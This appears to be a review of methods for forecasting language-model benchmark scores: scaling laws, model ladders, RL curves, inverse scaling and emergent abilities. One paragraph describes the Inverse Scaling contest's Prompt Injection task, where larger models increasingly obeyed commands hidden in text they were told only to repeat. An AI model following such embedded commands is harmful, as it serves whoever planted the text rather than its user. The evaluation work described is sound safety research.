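In February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release, Stephen McAleese published a forecast of its MMLU score based on public information. McAleese estimated the model's compute, used a published scaling law to convert it to a loss, and converted the loss to an MMLU score with a straight line fitted to earlier models. The forecast was 79.4%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

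GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, so McAleese was forecasting an unpublished result rather than the performance of an untrained model. McAleese also had to guess figures that the developer knew. The compute estimate was 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of Epoch AI's later estimate of 2.2 × 10²⁵. Working backwards from the actual score, McAleese estimated that GPT-4's loss was 1.85, compared with 1.87 in the forecast. If that is right, an error of about 1% in the loss corresponded to an error of 7 points in the score.

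McAleese considered the forecast fairly accurate, because 79.4% is only 8.1% below GPT-4's score of 86.4%. A reader disagreed, replying that the forecast implied an error rate of 20.6%, about 50% more mistakes than GPT-4 made with its error rate of 13.6%. McAleese answered that nobody could have known GPT-4 would come so close to 100%, given that GPT-3 had scored 43.9%.

Both calculations are correct, and the choice of baseline matters at least as much. McAleese predicted 35.5 points of GPT-4's 42.5-point improvement over GPT-3, which is impressive. But the best published score before GPT-4 was 75.2%, and the forecast captured only 4.2 of the 11.2 points that GPT-4 added to that record. The second comparison is fairer, since anyone could have looked up the record and predicted a slightly higher score.

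### Model ladders

Bhagia and colleagues tested how little compute a developer would need to forecast scores on individual benchmarks. They trained a ladder of 16 models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and training each size on four amounts of text. The targets were the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models from the open OLMo 2 family. Training the ladder took less than 1% of the compute used to train both targets. The table lists the errors of the two-stage method in percentage points.

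| Benchmark | Subject | Number of questions | Error for the 7B model | Error for the 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge in 57 subjects | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | Plausible continuations of a scene | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa | Social situations | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | Common sense | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
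| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The average error was about 4 points, but the errors varied considerably between benchmarks. The MMLU forecast was accurate enough for a developer to rely on, while the ARC-Challenge forecast was more than 10 points too low.

Part of this unevenness is predictable. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the loss of their largest small model on each benchmark fluctuated between successive saved versions near the end of training. Benchmarks with larger fluctuations tended to have larger errors in the conversion from loss to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.82 for the 7B model. A developer can make the same check before the large run and give less weight to forecasts for the noisy benchmarks.

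Errors in the two stages can add up or cancel, so an accurate final number is weak evidence that both stages work. On ARC-Challenge, the forecast of the 7B model's loss was wrong by 7% and the conversion to accuracy by 8%, for a combined error of 17% of the actual score. On Winogrande, a test of pronoun reference, the conversion was wrong by 24%, but the combined error was only 9%. The researchers had left Winogrande out of their main results because its measurements were noisy.

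These were held-out tests, which matter when choosing a method. When the researchers used loss on ordinary web text instead of loss on the correct answers, the prediction errors for the 7B model fell to about 1 point on each of the two ARC benchmarks, and the average error over all eight benchmarks fell from 3.8 points to about 2. They still recommend loss on the correct answers because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, where the comparison is more reliable because they have far more questions. This argument is sensible, but the researchers could make it only after seeing the results.

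Shrinking the ladder to only 0.1% of the 7B model's compute also raised the error on MMLU from about 1% of the actual score to about 12%. The full ladder was less accurate for a 32-billion-parameter model than for the two original targets, but its predictions were still within 3 points of the actual scores on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa.

All these forecasts are for a format in which the scorer compares the model's loss on each possible answer. People usually show the model all the options and ask for a letter instead. Models do no better than chance at this until they have several billion parameters. To forecast MMLU in this format, Bhagia and colleagues had to use results from the target runs, up to halfway through training for the 7B model and a quarter of the way for the 13B model. The errors were below half a point, but by that stage a developer has already spent much of the training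 budget.

### The direct law on larger models

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested their direct law on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and forecast the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2.0 points and ranged from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K.

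The researchers fitted the law only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The 2-point average therefore applies to abilities that the small models already had to some degree. The law also assumes that accuracy would reach 100% with unlimited compute, although many benchmarks contain mislabelled questions that would prevent this. They suggest a version with a lower ceiling for those benchmarks.

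They compared the law with a more flexible curve that can bend once on logarithmic axes. The flexible curve was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks but had a slightly higher average error, 2.5 points. It generally fitted the small models better, so a better fit did not reliably predict better extrapolation.

Researchers disagree about whether to forecast accuracy directly or through the loss. The table shows the average errors from three comparisons, in percentage points.

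| Study | Direct method | Through the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | 1.5 | 4.4 to 4.7 |
| Xu and colleagues | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| Bhagia and colleagues | More than 30 | About 4 |

The numbers are not comparable between rows because the models and benchmarks differ. The odd result in the last row probably comes from the formula. Bhagia and colleagues combined their two stages into a single equation with seven adjustable numbers and fitted it to just 16 finished models. On CommonsenseQA, the resulting curve didn't change with model size. The Apple law has two adjustable numbers and was fitted to many more runs. In the two-stage method, versions of the ladder's models saved partway through training supplied about 1,400 data points for the second stage, which made up for the small number of models. So the direct method looks better when a developer can do many runs at a fixed ratio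 of text to model size, and the two-stage method looks better when there are only a few runs.

Forecasts can also go wrong because benchmark questions differ in difficulty, so the overall score combines many different curves. Small models already find some questions easy, scores on others rise steadily with model size, and scores on the rest stay near zero until the model is large. To separate these curves, Xu and colleagues ran each question 100 times on each small model, grouped questions whose pass rates rose in a similar way, and dropped the groups with no usable trend. They then forecast scores for the remaining groups and used a fitted curve to estimate the score on the full benchmark.

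For a 70-billion-parameter model trained with about 27 times the compute of the largest small one, this technique reduced the average error over eight benchmarks to 1.6 points, with no error above 2.4. However, its last step relied on the results of another finished model of similar ability. Without that step, the average error was 4.0 points, worse than with the simple direct method. The technique is therefore better suited to forecasting a model that is catching up with existing ones than one that is more capable than any of them.

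### Small models that score near zero

A standard curve can forecast badly when the small models have almost no successes. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tested the Delphi models on GSM8K, where scores stay near zero up to about 10²² FLOP. The largest model, at 10²³ FLOP, scored 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP underpredicted that score by 13 points. Adding models of up to 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the target's compute, reduced the error only to 12 points.

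Their remedy is to make the benchmark easier by a controlled amount. One version puts a worked solution in the prompt and hides some of its words. With half the words visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards solved more than 7% of the problems. The researchers then fitted a single formula to compute and the amount of help together,

accuracy = L + (A − L) / (1 + e^(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)))

where C is the logarithm of compute, H is the amount of help, and L and A are the lowest and highest accuracy the curve allows. (The full version also has a floor below which the forecast can't fall.) Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark.

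The most accurate version for Delphi blends the small model's next-token predictions with those of a stronger model that has seen the solution. Using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP, it predicted the score of the largest model, which used a thousand times more compute, to within 3 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

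The results are promising but retrospective. The main comparison also leaves out every case in which all the models in a family scored zero without help, because the forecast would have been trivial. It therefore covers only abilities that at least the largest model in each family turned out to have. A safety team would also want to know how often the method forecasts an ability that never appears.

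### Reinforcement learning

Similar curves have held for reinforcement learning, over a much shorter range. Here the forecaster tracks the share of problems that the model solves as training continues. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use an S-shaped formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start of training, and A is the upper limit it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

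They fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one chip) and extended it to 100,000. The pass rate closely followed the curve. A larger model's pass rate also closely followed its curve when they extended a fit from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings from three repeated runs agreed to within about 2 points, so differences of that size could be noise.

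Unlike the GPT-4 forecast, this one uses the early part of a run to predict the rest, so it can help a developer decide whether to continue a run but not whether to start one. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, though the model had not trained on them. The ceiling depends on technical details. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%, and some methods that looked better early in training had lower ceilings. A curve from an older training method may therefore be a poor guide to a newer one.

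In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the curves on benchmarks outside the training data. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, fitted curves to its scores, and continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics, the main subject of the training, but less reliable for coding and planning.

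They also compared the S-shaped formula with a simpler one in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, a pattern Meta reported in April 2026 for the training scores of its Muse Spark model. The two formulas were often nearly indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, a run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the steady gains, while a run trained on mathematics and code levelled off, as the S-shaped formula predicts. It was impossible to tell from the data available at the time of the forecast which would happen, and the gap between the formulas widens with further extrapolation. Both studies extended their curves by a factor of two or three, whereas Khatri and colleagues note that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3.

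## Why benchmark scores are harder to predict than loss

An accurate forecast of a model's loss can still lead to a poor forecast of its benchmark scores. In McAleese's forecast of GPT-4, an error of about 1% in the loss corresponded to an error of 7 points on MMLU. Researchers can reduce some of this extra error by changing how they score tests and train their small models. The rest comes from abilities that stall, jump or get worse as models grow.

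### From a probability to a mark

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much predictability is lost at each step from a model's raw probabilities to its accuracy. They used five families of open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between a model's compute and its score. A correlation of 1 means more compute always goes with a higher score. The table gives the results for ARC-Challenge.

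| Score on a question | How to calculate it | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the right answer | Take it directly from the model | About 90% |
| Probability of the right answer | Undo the logarithm | About 90% |
| Share among the listed choices | Divide by the total probability of all the listed choices | About 40% |
| Accuracy | Count 1 if the right answer has the largest share, otherwise 0 | Lower still |

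Undoing the logarithm keeps the models in the same order, so it doesn't change a rank correlation. The correlation drops sharply at the next step, when the calculation starts to include the probabilities of the wrong answers.

Suppose a test asks which planet is closest to the sun, Mercury or Venus. A small model gives "Mercury" a probability of 6% and "Venus" 4%, and spreads the other 90% over other words. Mercury has 60% of the probability given to the two options, so the model gets the question right. A larger model has learned that the answer should be one of the inner planets, and gives Mercury 12% and Venus 18%. The loss on the right answer has improved from 2.81 to 2.12, as a scaling law might predict, but Mercury's share has fallen to 40%, so the model gets the question wrong. If a still larger model gives Mercury 40% and Venus 20%, it gets the question right again.

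These effects don't necessarily cancel out over a long test. For example, a model might give the right answer a probability of 40% on each of 1,000 four-option questions. If it always divides the other 60% evenly among the wrong answers, it scores 100%. If it instead puts the whole 60% on one wrong answer in half of the questions, it scores 50%. The average probability of a wrong answer is 20% in both cases, so to predict the score, a forecaster would have to know how the model divides its probability on each question.

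Researchers often replace accuracy with a smoother measure when an ability seems to emerge suddenly. That helps less on multiple-choice benchmarks, because the smoother measures also depend on how much probability the model gives to the wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the Brier score correlated with compute about as poorly as the correct answer's share of the probability given to the listed choices.

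These results are for single questions, and scores on a whole benchmark can still be predictable, as the direct scaling law's good fits show. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong answer separately. The probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together as compute grows. But among questions where the right answer has the same probability, the probability of the wrong answers varies by several orders of magnitude, and it is unclear whether anyone could fit curves precise enough to predict the scores.

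### How many tasks follow a smooth trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how common well-behaved tasks are. They took 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of different sizes on several collections of text. For each task, they checked whether the scores closely followed a simple curve,

score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

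where a, b and c are fitted numbers. Scores on 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, did so.

The other 28 tasks followed five patterns. On some, scores fell as the loss improved. On others, they changed direction, scattered widely around a trend, or had no visible relation to the loss. In the fifth pattern, which the paper calls breakthrough scaling, scores stayed flat and then climbed steeply along an S-shaped curve.

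The share of tasks that can be forecast could be higher or lower than 39%. It could be higher because the test classifies an S-shaped rise as irregular, while two-stage forecasting methods use S-shaped curves and can predict such a task if the small models have already begun to improve on it. It could be lower because the test checks how well a curve fits finished models, and a task that looks smooth among them may stop following the curve at a larger size.

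The choice of text for measuring loss matters too, because researchers have to compare models trained on different data by their loss on the same text, and there is no obvious right choice. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture that includes code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, RedPajama looked like the better training data when they measured loss on C4, but C4 looked better when they measured loss on code in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, the two datasets looked equally good when they measured loss on C4, but C4 looked far better when they measured it on code.

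This is probably because a model trained on web pages predicts code badly, even if it handles conversations well. Its benchmark scores then look impressive for a model with such a high loss. A developer who used this comparison to choose training data could pick the wrong collection even with no error in the curve fitting.

### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Scores on some tasks fall as models get larger or train for longer, which is called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest, launched in 2022, that offered up to $250,000 in prizes for such tasks. Entrants developed their tasks on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, and the organisers then tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to exclude tasks that exploited a quirk of one model family. The organisers received 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes, but no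 first or second prizes, partly because the entries did not show convincingly enough that the failures would matter in the real world.

The winning tasks are easy for people. In one, the model must finish "Absence makes the heart grow" so that the sentence ends in "heavy". Larger models have learned the proverb better and are more likely to write "fonder". Another task adds "not" to ordinary questions, such as what a beagle is not a type of. Small models answer at random, while larger ones answer as if the "not" were missing and choose "dog" with high confidence. A third tests a simple logical inference that people often get wrong, and larger models may have learned this mistake from their training text.

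The best-known of the tasks is Hindsight Neglect, in which the model judges whether someone was right to take a bet. In one question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. The bet is worth 0.94 × (−$50) + 0.06 × $5 = −$46.70 on average, so taking it was a mistake, even though David wins. Before the question, the model sees ten solved examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The examples therefore fit two rules, judging a bet by its expected value or by its outcome, but the two rules give opposite answers for David's bet.

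On the Hindsight Neglect task, small models answered at random. From about 10²² FLOP, models did worse than chance because they could now notice the link between outcomes and answers. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5. A forecaster extending that trend would have predicted a very low score for GPT-4, but it scored 100%. OpenAI presented the result as evidence that some abilities remain hard to predict. McKenzie and colleagues are unsure whether GPT-4 belongs in the same series as the earlier models, and OpenAI's report doesn't make clear whether the tested version had been through reinforcement learning, so the reversal may not be due to size alone.

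Google's PaLM models provide a cleaner test because they form a single family. The largest was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the original contest. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that PaLM's scores fell and then rose again on six of the eleven tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one. This recovery is weaker than the near-complete one Anwar and colleagues describe. Even where scores turned upwards, the largest model was often no better than the smallest, and on the proverb task it was still worse.

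Wei and colleagues propose that each task contains an easier "distractor" task. In their account, a small model can do neither task, and a medium-sized model can do only the distractor, such as continuing the proverb, so it does worse than chance. A large model can recognise the real task and do it. They did not test this explanation directly, but their prompting experiments fit it. Adding one solved example to the prompt ended the steady decline on all four remaining tasks, and a worked explanation of the example helped further on most of the tasks they tried.

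A trend can also reverse as models get larger. In the contest's Prompt Injection task, the model has to repeat or capitalise sentences without obeying any commands in them. Performance improved up to about 10²¹ FLOP, as models learned to follow the pattern, then got worse as larger models started to follow the commands. Someone who had tested only the smaller models would have forecast growing resistance to this kind of attack. Training models to follow instructions may worsen performance on the task, since the models with the highest loss had received such training.

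Inverse scaling can occur on standard benchmarks as well as on tasks designed to produce it. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) tested eight Pythia models at different points in training, using ten of the prize-winning tasks and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. It found that performance can also drop during training, and warned that an improving score on a well-established benchmark may suddenly get worse.

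Recent models still have the problem on a minority of questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found 115 questions on which larger models did worse, 3.9% to 11.3% of each benchmark. Small models averaged 66% on these questions and large ones 42%. That gap somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the researchers selected these questions because larger models did worse on them. Limiting the length of the answers changed which models scored higher.

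For models that also process images, *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) collected 375 cases in which the larger of two models did worse on a subtask. When the models reasoned step by step, the larger one did better in 101 of these cases but still did clearly worse in 96. Prompting therefore explains some of these failures, but far from all of them.

### Why a fitted trend can't reveal its turning point

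Like the two formulas for reinforcement learning, a steady trend and one that later turns can be practically identical over the range a developer has measured. Suppose a benchmark score follows a smooth upward trend T(C), minus a fall that sets in around a compute of C*:

score = T(C) − 40 / (1 + (C*/C)^k)

The fall eventually reaches 40 points, and k determines how suddenly it arrives. The table gives its size at different amounts of compute.

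| Compute | Fall if k = 2 | Fall if k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth of C* | 0.004 points | Less than 0.000001 points |
| One tenth of C* | 0.4 points | 0.004 points |
| C* | 20 points | 20 points |
| Ten times C* | 39.6 points | Almost 40 points |

A score on a 500-question test is uncertain by about 2 points, so a developer whose largest small model uses a tenth of C* would see nothing unusual. The test would need more than 60,000 questions to reduce the uncertainty to 0.2 points, which is enough to detect the gentler fall, and no realistic test could detect the sharper fall.

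*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which introduced a formula for curves with such breaks, found the same limit in practice. The paper studied small networks learning to add four-digit numbers. Their performance began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples, but the formula predicted the rest of the curve accurately only when the researchers included runs from past the break, with at least 720 examples. The paper concludes that no current method can predict a sharp break well beyond the measured range, even with unlimited repeated runs.

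Gentler breaks do affect measurements taken before them. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a task in which a network is given 40 bits and must learn whether four particular bits contain an odd number of ones. The network appears to make no progress for the first few hundred training steps. Averaging more than 100 runs for every data point revealed enough of a signal to predict the later improvement, but only because the measurements came close enough to the break. Repeating a run 100 times is practical for a tiny network but too expensive for a large language model.

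### Poorly tuned small models

Small models can also mislead a forecaster if their developer trained them badly. Before each run, a developer chooses hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that training doesn't adjust. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that researchers rarely search long enough for good settings and so have wrongly dismissed small models as unreliable.

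Researchers fitted loss laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on models with up to 268 million. With 4 combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to estimate one. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. The long-debated choice of how to count parameters made little difference by comparison.

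Small models need more tuning because fewer combinations of settings work well for them. About 8% of the combinations brought a 4-million-parameter model within 0.1 bits per character of its best loss, compared with 28% for a 134-million-parameter model. Someone who tries four random combinations has a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. Small models will therefore tend to look worse than they should, which distorts the curve. The extra tuning takes little compute, since a 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one chip, and a single run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 such runs.

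Even so, Lourie, Cho and colleagues warn against relying on extrapolation alone. They fitted laws to separate samples of 128 runs each. The laws gave similar predictions near the data but different ones farther from it, because they implied very different values for the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. This uncertainty affected a comparison of two ways to arrange a network's layers. One design was better at every size they tried, but whether the other would eventually overtake it depended on whether they assumed that both would approach the same final loss.

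The study strongly answers doubts about loss laws at small scale, but it only partly answers the reanalysis of 46 tasks, because all its scaling laws are for loss. Poor tuning probably adds noise to benchmark scores too, but a perfectly tuned series of models could still switch from Mercury to Venus, or learn a distractor task before the real one. The paper cites the 39% figure and acknowledges that researchers often can't predict abilities in advance.

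### When equal loss means equal ability

Forecasting abilities from loss is harder because models with the same loss can have different abilities. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared loss on general text with loss on the right answers to benchmark questions, using more than 6,000 saved versions of models and changing one part of the training process at a time. Changing the training data considerably shifted the relation between the two losses. Model size, the length of text a model could read at once, and most training settings had almost no effect on it. Switching between Llama and Mamba, which process text in very different ways, changed it only slightly.

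The table compares four of their models, each with about 420 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages. The losses on right answers are averages over five benchmarks, including MMLU.

| Model type | Training data | Average loss on general text | Average loss on right answers | Loss on right answers to MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
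| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |

All four models predict general text about equally well, but the two trained on educational pages score much higher on MMLU than the two trained on C4.

These results are for loss, not accuracy. Mamba's loss on ARC-Challenge followed the fitted law even though its accuracy never rose above chance. Lourie, Cho and colleagues did check accuracy on a few tasks easy enough for small models, and both of their network designs followed the same trend.

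The rule also has exceptions when the data stays the same. Mayilvahanan and colleagues mention that gradually adding layers to a shallow network during training changes how loss translates into accuracy. At ByteDance, smaller models sometimes scored higher than larger ones with the same loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on other tasks. The evidence supports the rule as a strong tendency among conventionally trained models. A developer can use it to choose between two architectures without forecasting any particular ability.

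Developers often change their data, though. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models on the same sources in different proportions, and the two series got different scores on HellaSwag and a set of reasoning tasks for the same compute. To account for this, they learned a weight for each token in 550 sample texts, so that tokens related to a given ability count for more, and used the weighted loss to predict the benchmark score. In tests on larger open models, the mean squared error was around 0.001, or a typical miss of about 3 percentage points. But learning the weights requires models with known scores on the benchmark, so the method is of little use for an ability that no model has yet shown.

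### What better measurement can remove

Some irregular trends come from the test rather than the model. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in one group's results and followed a clean curve in the other's, perhaps because one version of the test had fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's results seemed to show no trend only because its models' losses were too similar to reveal one. Lourie, Hu and Cho excluded another task from their main analysis because the testing software had contained a wrong answer key.

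A flawed test can also exaggerate inverse scaling. In the contest's logic task, the correct answer to every question is "Yes". Small models scored close to 100% and most of the larger ones close to 0%, but this drop may partly reflect a change in which word the models tended to output regardless of the question. Including questions whose correct answer is "No" would have separated that tendency from the ability to reason.

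Developers can correct all these faults and tune their small models properly before an expensive run. When small models score zero, adding hints to the questions, as van Adrichem and colleagues do, can reveal differences that ordinary accuracy misses. Competition from wrong answers is harder to remove. A developer can avoid it by forecasting the probability of the right answer instead of the score, but these are different quantities, and users will still see the answer the model chooses.

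Averaging over many tasks makes the curve smoother but hides how individual tasks change. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Gadre and colleagues found clearer trends in the average of dozens of benchmarks than in single ones. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* contrasts smooth averages with individual tasks that improve, level off or decline. Random errors partly cancel in an average, but so do real changes in opposite directions. If 45 tasks improve by 2 points each and one gets worse by 30, the average still rises by 1.3 points. The average is a reasonable guide to whether a company's next model will be better overall, but not to how it will do on a particular task that worries a safety team.

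Better measurement also can't compensate for small models that were trained on different data from the planned one, or that are too small to reach the scale where scores change sharply. The developer can fix the first problem by training a new series of small models on the right data mixture. The only remedy for the second is to train models large enough to reach that scale, and by then the forecast has lost much of its value.

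## Predicting a complex task from its component steps and skills

A small model that never finishes a long task may still get many of its steps right, and a forecaster can measure how often. If a task needs k steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent of each other, then

probability of completing the task = p^k

| Success rate on each step | Task with 10 steps | Task with 50 steps |
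|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

Steady progress on the steps looks like a sudden jump on the whole task. A model that completes each step with probability p = 80% would finish a 50-step task about once in 70,000 attempts, but a tester could measure p from a few hundred steps. To predict a larger model's success rate on the whole task, the forecaster can extend the trend in p to that model and raise the result to the power k, the number of steps.

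Small errors in the forecast for p grow in the same way. If the forecast for p is 95% and the true value is 97%, the task forecast is 60% instead of 74% for the 10-step task and 8% instead of 22% for the 50-step task.

The result also depends on whether the steps fail independently. Suppose each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time. If failures are independent, the model completes the task about 60% of the time. With the same step rates, it could complete the task anywhere from 50% of the time, if no two failures ever happen in the same attempt, to 95%, if all the failures happen in the same attempts.

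### The debate over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of abilities that large models had and smaller ones did not, and called them emergent. On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models until about 10²³. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating the scores of smaller models.

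The p^k formula can explain part of this pattern. Berti and colleagues cite results for three-digit addition in which models with 6 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80%. If each answer has three digits and the model gets each digit right independently, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of the score, or 22%, 43% and 93%. Accuracy per digit therefore rose by about 19 points per doubling of model size between the two smaller models, while the score rose only from 1% to 8%, and by about 13 points per doubling after that.

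Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this into a general explanation. They assume that loss falls smoothly with the number of parameters, N, so that

p = e^(−(N/c)^α)

accuracy ≈ p^L

where p is the probability of getting one token right, L is the number of tokens in the answer, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. They tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the models improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model turned out to score above chance. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^L implies.

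More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-bench depended on one of two all-or-nothing scores, exact match or multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation from p^k, because the grade changes when the right option becomes more probable than the likeliest wrong one. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice results with the Brier score, the jumps they checked disappeared. However, Schaeffer's 2024 study of multiple-choice tests found that the Brier score was only loosely related to compute, so switching to the Brier score helps a forecaster less than partial credit does in arithmetic.

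Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring rule and called it "at best an incomplete explanation". On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers fell while accuracy was still close to chance. But they couldn't use the loss to predict the scale at which accuracy would start to rise.

Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens measures arithmetic poorly. If the right answer is 9724 and a model writes 2724, only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also point out that accuracy still rises from below 10% to almost 100% between the smaller models and the largest, and that a logarithmic axis makes this rise look gentle. Both points are fair from a user's perspective, because someone who needs a correct sum gains little from partial credit. They matter less for forecasting, since the formula implies a steep rise in accuracy. Partial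 credit is useful to forecasters if it improves early enough for them to anticipate that rise.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Some jumps in performance remain even when researchers use a continuous measure. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested saved versions of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on MMLU and a Chinese exam benchmark. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score all began to improve only when pretraining loss fell below a certain value. That value can help developers forecast the performance of other models trained on similar data, but they can't find it until some model has crossed it.

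Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Gu and colleagues that produced a sharp change in loss itself. Gu's team mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text. Below a critical proportion of biographies, a model memorised almost none of the facts, even when each one appeared thousands of times in training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures of small models, including word length and vocabulary.

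Luck in training is another possible cause. Zhao and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on counting and addition, changing only the random seed. Near the size where the ability appeared, the runs split into a successful group and a failed group. The split remained when they replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer.

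Chance variation between training runs can make a smooth change look sudden. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed ones 10%, and the chance of success is 20% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one. The average score then rises steadily with size, from 26% to 50% to 74%, but a developer who trains one model of each size could easily get 10%, 10% and 90%. Developers usually can't afford to repeat their largest run, so a forecast for an ability like this should give a probability of success rather than a single score.

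However, according to Berti and colleagues, a study by Sun and Wang examined 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of them. This is good evidence that scores change gradually across the whole population of models. It is weaker evidence about any one series, because if scores in different families jump at different model sizes, pooling the families makes the overall change look gradual.

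*Agentic Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The metric explanation accounts for many of the original examples, though a gradual change that nobody measured surprises a forecaster as much as a real jump does. Schaeffer and colleagues never claimed that real jumps were impossible. In 2025, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argued that no score curve could settle the matter, because an ability is emergent in the sense used in physics and biology only if an internal reorganisation of the network explains it. Berti and colleagues adopt this standard and note that most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list have not been tested against it.

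### Theories that build abilities from skills

The p^k formula takes the success rate of each step as given. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) try to derive how quickly a model learns to combine skills as it grows.

The theory assumes that every passage of text requires several skills, combined at random. One of its examples is the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence". To work out who "they" are, a reader needs to understand pronouns and causes and to know something about councils and demonstrations. The theory also assumes that misunderstandings of this kind account for the model's excess loss, which is the amount by which its loss exceeds the lowest any model could achieve.

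A model that misunderstands 10% of passages must still be fairly good at most skills, because the skills are mixed at random and the failures can't all involve the same large group of them. By the scaling law that Arora and Goyal use, ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data roughly halve the excess loss, which reduces misunderstandings to 5% of passages. If the passages are then paired at random, at most 10% of the pairs contain a misunderstood passage, so the larger model is at least as good at pairs of skills as the smaller one was at single skills. Another tenfold increase in both parameters and data gives the same competence at combinations of four. Since compute is proportional to parameters times data, each doubling of the number of skills combined requires about 100 times as much compute.

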